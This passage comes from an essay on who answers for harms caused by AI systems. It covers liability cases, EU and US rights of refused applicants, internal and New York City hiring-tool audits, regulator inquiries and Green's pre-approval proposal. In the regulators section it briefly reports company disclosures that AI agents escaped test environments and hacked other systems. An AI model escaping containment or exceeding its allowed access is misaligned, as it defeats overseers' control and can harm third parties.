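- She can accept that it was wrong but offer an excuse, for example that she couldn't reasonably have known about the former partner.
- She can show that the harm lay outside her role, or that the agent did not cause it.
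- She can acknowledge the harm and apologise.

Blame becomes appropriate only if she can neither justify nor excuse it. This approach closes much of the gap Matthias described, because the customer gets an answer and the manager isn't punished for bad luck. It also resembles Bovens's definition of accountability, except that a moral right to demand reasons doesn't guarantee that anyone will respond.

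Several people can be answerable for the same harm, such as the manager who wrote a clear rule and the supplier whose software failed to carry it out. Baum and colleagues write that "Responsibility is not a pie", meaning that one person's responsibility doesn't shrink when someone else is also responsible. They therefore think AI is more likely to produce an abundance of responsible people than a gap in responsibility. In practice, the manager and the supplier may still each tell the customer to ask the other first.

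The account covers one person who sets the terms for an agent. Baum and colleagues say it needs further work before it applies to institutions, or to several people who share control. Until someone does that work, a lender should decide in advance which of its managers will reply to the customer.

### Moral luck and the illusion of control

Strict answerability seems unfair because it can depend on luck. If two lenders use the same agent and rules, and one customer opens her own letter while the other customer's former partner opens hers, only the second lender's manager has to explain herself.

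Baum and colleagues admit that their account redistributes luck without removing it, since a manager may be lucky or unlucky in whether the rules she wrote cover the cases that arise. But they argue that an unlucky manager is not to blame if her rules were adequate when she wrote them, and that accepting some luck is part of taking on a role.

This reply works if being asked for reasons does the manager little harm. In many offices, having to explain an incident to the board is damaging whatever the explanation. The experiments on human and AI teammates also suggest that observers will judge her more responsible than the facts justify. A lender that wants honest explanations should therefore keep them separate from discipline until it has established what happened.

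Another objection is that written rules and inspection records create an illusion of control if they become a formality. Baum and colleagues reply that their approach makes the illusion easier to spot, because inspectors can check whether the rules state real reasons or are just a checklist, and whether anyone looked for patterns across the agent's actions. A manager also remains answerable whether or not she completed the paperwork.

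They concede that none of this prevents the illusion. A customer who receives a polished explanation can't tell whether the reviews it mentions were serious. The moral account also leaves open who should pay her, which is a question for the law.

### Who has to pay, and what a claimant must prove

Recent legal developments answer that question in different ways:

| Development | Who may have to pay | What the claimant must prove |
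|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Canada, 2024) | The company that uses the chatbot | A misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care, reasonable reliance on the statement and a resulting loss |
| *Mobley v. Workday* (United States, undecided) | Possibly the software vendor, as the employer's agent | That employers delegated hiring functions to the vendor, and that its tools discriminated, for example by disproportionately excluding older applicants |
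| AB 316 (California, in force since January 2026) | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system, if another law makes them liable | Whatever that other law requires |
| Product Liability Directive (EU, from 9 December 2026) | The maker of a product or component, including software, and sometimes an importer or other supplier | A defect, damage of a kind the directive covers and a causal link, but not fault |

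In the first case, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts.

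Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday tests whether a vendor can be liable as well as its customers. He alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of its customers. The court reasoned that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim in a nationwide collective action. That ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated, and Workday denies that it did.

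For a claim about unequal effects, Mobley must identify a practice that puts older applicants at a disadvantage, but he doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. The defendant may then try to justify the practice. Mobley will need evidence about many applicants, which is hard to get without access to the vendor's records.

California's AB 316 is the most direct legal response to the idea of a responsibility gap. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. But the law creates no new right to compensation, and it leaves other defences in place. Defendants may still dispute what caused the harm, argue that someone else was at fault or present evidence that the harm was unforeseeable. The unforeseeability argument is close to Matthias's main point. A lender, for example, could still argue that no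 reasonable lender would have expected its AI agent to act as it did.

The EU directive avoids that argument for the harms it covers, because the manufacturer's fault is irrelevant. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. National courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. They can also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. These powers help people who can't inspect a model themselves. The manufacturer has some defences, and countries may keep one for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time.

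The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination by itself. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but has since withdrawn it (Medsker and Virmani, 2026, *The accountability vacuum*).

### How these rules apply to the lender

The customer who never received her $400 has the simplest claim. The lender charged her by mistake and still owes her the money, whichever account the agent paid. She doesn't need to prove that anyone was careless or show how the agent works.

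She may have lost more than $400. Suppose she relied on the agent's message that the money was on its way, paid her rent and incurred a $35 overdraft charge. Under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, the lender would probably have to cover the charge if it had not taken reasonable care to make the agent's messages accurate. The missing recipient check would be good evidence that it had not. In California, AB 316 would stop the lender from arguing in its defense that the agent caused the harm autonomously.

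The applicant with two jobs has a harder case. Her loss is financial, so the EU directive gives her no claim against the vendor, even if the scoring system is defective. If she had been injured by a faulty medical device instead, she could claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness.

In the EU, her best route may be Article 82 of the GDPR, which entitles people to compensation for damage caused by a breach of data protection law. She would have to prove a breach, such as the use of inaccurate data about her income, and show that it caused her damage. If the lender and the vendor are both responsible for damage from the same processing, she can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can recover the other's share. She therefore doesn't have to work out which firm lost the second wage. The rule is close to Baum and colleagues' point that holding one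 party responsible doesn't leave less responsibility for the others.

Discrimination law might help if the missing wage mostly affects women. *Mobley* concerns hiring, so it wouldn't settle whether a credit vendor is liable. But a court that followed its reasoning would ask how much of the decision the lender had handed over to the vendor. A vendor whose scores the officers almost always accept would be in a weak position, as SCHUFA was in the European case on credit scores.

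The applicant must also show what the mistake cost her. If another lender gave her the same loan a week later at the same rate, she may have lost very little. If she had to borrow at a much higher rate, she can claim the extra interest. Without evidence of her second wage and of the loan she could otherwise have had, she may prove the error and still receive nothing.

### Paying before anyone agrees on blame

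A company can compensate a victim's family before anyone has determined who was at fault. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within eleven days of the crash (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*). The prosecutor didn't reach a decision about the company until almost a year later, and Vasquez didn't plead guilty until more than five years later. Her lawyers were still arguing about Uber's share of the blame at the sentencing.

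An early settlement spares the injured person a long dispute, but it can end her chance to learn what happened. The family's lawyer did not reveal the terms of Uber's settlement. The public learned about the disabled braking and the missing second operator because federal investigators had the power to obtain that information. A small lender that settles quickly with a customer may face no such investigation.

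The lender can compensate the customer before it establishes what went wrong. It should refund the $400 on the day she complains, cover her overdraft charge and not require her to drop her request for an explanation. Its contract with the agent's supplier can specify when the supplier must reimburse it. The engineer, the technical manager and the supplier may spend weeks disputing why nobody noticed the missing recipient check, but the customer won't have to wait for her money. When they finish, the operations manager must still send her a letter explaining what went wrong.

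## Review by affected people, auditors and regulators

The operations manager's letter can contain only what the lender found out and chose to include. A customer who doubts it needs a forum that can question the lender and act on the answers. The forum needs information, independence and power over consequences, and having two of these usually doesn't make up for lacking the third. An applicant who has never heard of the broker's file can't ask about the missing wage. An auditor who hopes for more work from the head of credit has a reason not to ask about it. A consumer group might ask and learn the whole story, but it can't order the lender to reopen a case.

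| Forum | What it can see | What it can demand | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Her own case | Her data, an explanation and sometimes a fresh decision | The decision about her |
| Internal auditor | Most of what happens inside the firm | Documents and tests, if the board supports the audit | The system before launch, if managers agree |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the client or the law allows | Whatever its contract or the law allows | Often only what the public knows |
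| Regulator | The records of many firms, once it asks | Documents, tests and testimony, backed by penalties | The firm's conduct, and sometimes whether it may sell a product |

### What a refused applicant can ask for

Suppose the lender operates in the EU and refuses the applicant with two jobs in January 2028, just after the AI Act's high-risk duties begin. She can use several rules:

| Rule | When it applies | What she can get |
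|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | A firm processes her personal data | Notice, a copy of her data and its source; for solely automated decisions, also meaningful information about the logic |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision with serious effects rests solely on automated processing | Human intervention, and a chance to give her view and contest the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The lender bases a decision with serious effects on the output of an Annex III system, and she thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
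| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | A credit assessment involves automated processing of her data | An explanation, a chance to respond and a review of the decision |

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so the lender can argue that it doesn't apply because a loan officer spent two minutes on the file. The SCHUFA ruling weakens this argument where officers nearly always follow the score, but the applicant doesn't know how often they do.

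Article 86 avoids this problem because it also covers decisions that a person made using the system's output. However, it entitles her only to an explanation and doesn't require anyone to reconsider the refusal. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It may therefore matter more to rejected job applicants than to borrowers, because borrowers are already covered by the Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries were due to apply from 20 November 2026.

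Applicants probably can't use Article 86 before December 2027, because it depends on the postponed rules for Annex III systems. Most of the Act came into force in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline. Even in 2028, the exemption for older systems may still cover the lender.

The applicant's case could go like this:

1. **Notice.** The refusal letter mentions that the lender used an AI system. Otherwise she might assume that an officer had looked at her income and found it too low.
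2. **Access.** She asks for a copy of her data. The lender has one month to reply, or up to three if the request is complex. The reply gives her monthly income as €1,300 and names the broker as the source. She earns €2,200.
3. **Explanation.** She asks how her income affected the result. The lender replies that the system would have recommended approval at €1,700.
4. **Challenge.** She sends both payslips, asks the lender to correct her record and requests a review. An officer with the authority to change the decision looks at the case again.
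5. **Complaint.** If the lender still refuses to correct the record, she can complain to the data protection authority, which has three months to tell her about progress or the outcome. She can also go to court.

The EU Court of Justice set a standard for explaining automated decisions in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. A firm that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

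In the lender's case, the copy of the applicant's data is more useful to her than the explanation. She knows what she earns, so she can spot the error in her recorded income without understanding the model. That knowledge would not help her if the system had recorded her income correctly but given it too little weight.

These rights are also slow to use. She may need the loan this week, but a complaint could take half a year. The review may also end in another refusal, since none of these rules entitles her to a loan. The lender could save her most of this trouble by adding one sentence to every refusal letter, such as "We assessed your monthly income as €1,300."

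### Audit from inside the company

An auditor can look for the pattern that the applicant can't see. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, proposed a method for internal audit in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Employees who didn't build the system examine it before launch, in five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors review the system's purpose and the harm it could do. At the lender, they would ask who might lose access to credit.
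2. **Mapping.** They work out who is involved and interview them. An engineer might mention that the income field has room for one employer.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the documents that the developers should have produced, such as descriptions of the data and the model. A missing document is itself a finding.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail and rank the failures by likelihood and severity. They could submit applications that differ only in how many employers pay the same total income.
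5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the organisation's principles, and agree with the developers on a plan to reduce the risks or on abandoning the system.

The main advantages of internal audit are that employees can read code and training data that a company would never show to outsiders, and can recommend changes before the system is used to make decisions. But as Raji and colleagues acknowledge, internal auditors share their employer's interests. They may also have to keep working with the managers whose systems they audit, and the public may never see their reports.

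The lender's auditors can inspect its records and the officers' decisions, but the model belongs to the vendor. The vendor's auditors can read the code but don't know what the officers do with the score. To review the whole process, the two firms' auditors would have to work together, which the lender could require in the contract.

### Outside audits in New York

Outside auditors are in principle more independent, and New York City requires them for some hiring tools. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex and race, but an employer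 may keep using a tool even if the audit finds large differences.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers for audit results and notices in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each site. After checks, the researchers had found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Only 11 had published both.

The 95% of employers without a published audit may not all have broken the law. Some might not use such a tool, and others might have sent their notices by email. More importantly, employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies if an employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore need an audit when another using the same software doesn't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers'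 questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. It also makes the published results hard to interpret. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below the four-fifths warning level. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below it, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a bad result could help someone sue them. The unpublished audits may therefore show worse results than the published ones, but nobody outside these companies can check.

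### What the published audits measured

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Of this larger set, 53% included at least one ratio below four-fifths. Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants, and several audits had more unknown applicants than known ones.

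To see how much this matters, suppose an audit covers 100 women, of whom the tool selected 45, and that the tool selected 50% of men. The ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9, which passes. Now add *x* applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If they were all women, the true selection rate for women would lie between these limits:

45 ÷ (100 + x) and (45 + x) ÷ (100 + x)

With 50 applicants whose group is unknown, the rate could be from 30% to 63%, and the ratio from 0.6 to about 1.3. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that reported the number of unknown applicants, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below four-fifths. They accept that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share was 28%.

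Pooling data can also hide bias. The law lets an auditor combine records from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose one employer selects 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and another selects 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women. Each selects one sex at half the rate of the other, well below the four-fifths threshold. Together they select 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, so the pooled audit shows equal selection rates. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's official guidance because its worked example appears to merge data across employers and jobs.

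Some audits used no data from real applicants. Auditors may use test data when they have too few real records, and one audit that Gerchick and colleagues examined used scores from a random number generator. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor with no financial ties to the employer can still learn almost nothing about how the employer's tool treats people.

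### Who checks the auditors

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches in the same audits.

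The department's commissioner had already explained part of the difficulty in June 2025, when she told the city council that the department "is not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She added that few people had complained. Given the Comptroller's test calls, the low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying. Applicants also rarely know that a tool has scored them, so enforcement that relies on complaints will miss most breaches.

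The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since gained money, staff and a research division under a new commissioner, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The commissioner can issue subpoenas. These changes could fix the weak reviews and the lost phone calls, but the department would still have to enforce a law that lets employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

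Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive of audits, partly because some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They would also require each audit to identify the tool's version. An archive would make the audits easier to find and compare, but lawmakers would have to narrow employers' discretion separately. A lender that pays for an outside audit can avoid the worst faults on its own by giving the auditor its own applicants' records, including the officers' final decisions, and by committing, before the result is known, to publish it.

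### What regulators can demand

A regulator can review a developer's models without being invited. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can require developers to hand over documents and information, and it can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can also restrict a model's availability and fine the developer up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Benzinga's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face New EU AI Crackdown as Regulators Gain Enforcement Power* (2026)). Developers still don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model.

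The Commission's position changed quickly. In May, its officials were planning a trip to San Francisco to ask Anthropic about its Mythos model, according to people familiar with the plans cited in Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that in August the Commission took its first regulatory step under the Act by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies. The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

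On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its power over unfair and deceptive practices to examine the same two companies. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed both (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month, according to Axios, it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

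| Regulator | Stage reported by 5 December 2026 | Finding of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, more than 30 companies | Information requests sent | None reported |
| European Commission, Anthropic and OpenAI | Formal investigations planned | None reported |
| FTC, Anthropic and OpenAI | Inquiry open, with subpoenas and demands for testimony | None reported |

News coverage does not always distinguish between these stages. The Next Web published *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* in October, when the Commission had reportedly asked the companies how they contained and tested their models. The companies' disclosures show that the incidents happened, but not that anyone broke the law. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, so a formal investigation could end without a finding against either company.

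Even so, an inquiry can have effects before it ends. Executives have to give an account to people who can check it against documents, which covers the first two of Bovens's stages. The lender may also face consequences. If the Commission restricted the model behind the refund agent, the lender would have to handle 400 complaints a day without it, perhaps at short notice.

These powers don't directly help the applicant with two jobs, because her complaint is about a credit score. She would go to the data protection authority or the authority that enforces the AI Act's high-risk rules in her country. Either could ask the lender for its records of every refusal of an applicant with several employers. But an authority with thousands of complaints has to choose which ones to pursue, and it may not pursue one about a single wrongful refusal.

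### Green's case for approval before use

Applicants, outside auditors and regulators mostly act after a system has begun to affect people. Green's survey found little evidence that human reviewers work as policies assume. He proposes that government agencies should instead have to justify an algorithm before they use it. He calls this two-stage process institutional oversight.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report that answers two questions. One is whether it should use the algorithm in the decision at all. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, would be banned however accurate the technology became. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how far the agency can trust the algorithm. Green counts an algorithm as trustworthy only if it has passed rigorous tests for the task and outsiders can examine its code, data and development,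 with stronger evidence required when the stakes are higher.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, wholly or mainly | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

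The other question is how people and the algorithm will work together. If the agency plans to use human reviewers, it must show that they can do the job. Green suggests cheap online experiments with ordinary people first, then laboratory tests with the professionals who will use the system. The agency must also plan how to monitor reviewers afterwards, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities. The agency may use the combination only if the evidence shows that it improves decisions.

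In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides. Green's model for local governments is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A city department that wants surveillance technology must report on the technology's uses and effects, and the council discusses the report at a public meeting before voting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the procedure for new US regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how it responded to them.

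Green's proposal would require an agency to show that its human review works before that review counted for anything, whereas critics now usually have to show that it fails. The plan would also make it harder for leaders to blame an employee after a failure, because the leaders would have signed a document defending the choice of system.

### Costs of the proposal and replies to them

A small town may not have the money for experiments. Green's plan limits the cost by covering only high-stakes uses and starting with the cheapest tests. Agencies could also share results, although a test in one city may not predict how caseworkers behave in another. A town that can't afford to test whether its reviewers catch mistakes also has a reason not to rely on them.

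Delay does more harm when the existing process is bad. If loan officers make 100,000 decisions a year and get 10% wrong working alone, but would get 4.9% wrong with a scoring system, a year of hearings would result in 5,100 extra mistakes. Green could answer that nobody knows the 4.9% figure before testing. That justifies the time spent on testing, but not a long wait for a vote afterwards. A deadline for the vote would help, as would a small trial in which officers make the real decisions without seeing the score.

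New York's experience supports the objection about expertise. A city department missed most of the problems in 32 short audits, and a city council might do no better with a technical report. Officials also need to know which systems exist before they can approve them, and New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to City & State (2026). One reply is to have independent experts check whether the tests were sound and elected members decide what experts can't settle for them, such as how many wrongful refusals are acceptable. Green himself calls public participation in these decisions an open challenge.

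He also offers less evidence for his proposal than he demands of human review. He describes how the Cambridge procedure works, but not whether it improved decisions. A council could approve every report it receives, just as a loan officer can accept every recommendation. Governments could test the idea by introducing it in some departments before others and comparing their error rates, complaints and number of rejected systems.

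The plan suits private firms less well. A public agency acts for citizens, who have a claim to decide how it treats them, whereas a lender's customers don't elect its managers. A public vote on every scoring model would also expose trade secrets and slow down a dominant firm's competitors. A financial regulator could still apply the first stage by requiring a lender to submit evidence, before launch, that its scoring system and loan officers together make better decisions than the officers alone. The regulator would keep the vendor's secrets and publish a summary. US law already imposes a similar requirement on makers of many medical devices, who must justify them to the FDA before sale.

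Without such a rule, the lender could adopt part of the plan voluntarily. It could publish the results of its test on people with several employers and invite a consumer group to question the chief executive before she approves the system. The group couldn't veto her decision, but it might ask about second jobs.
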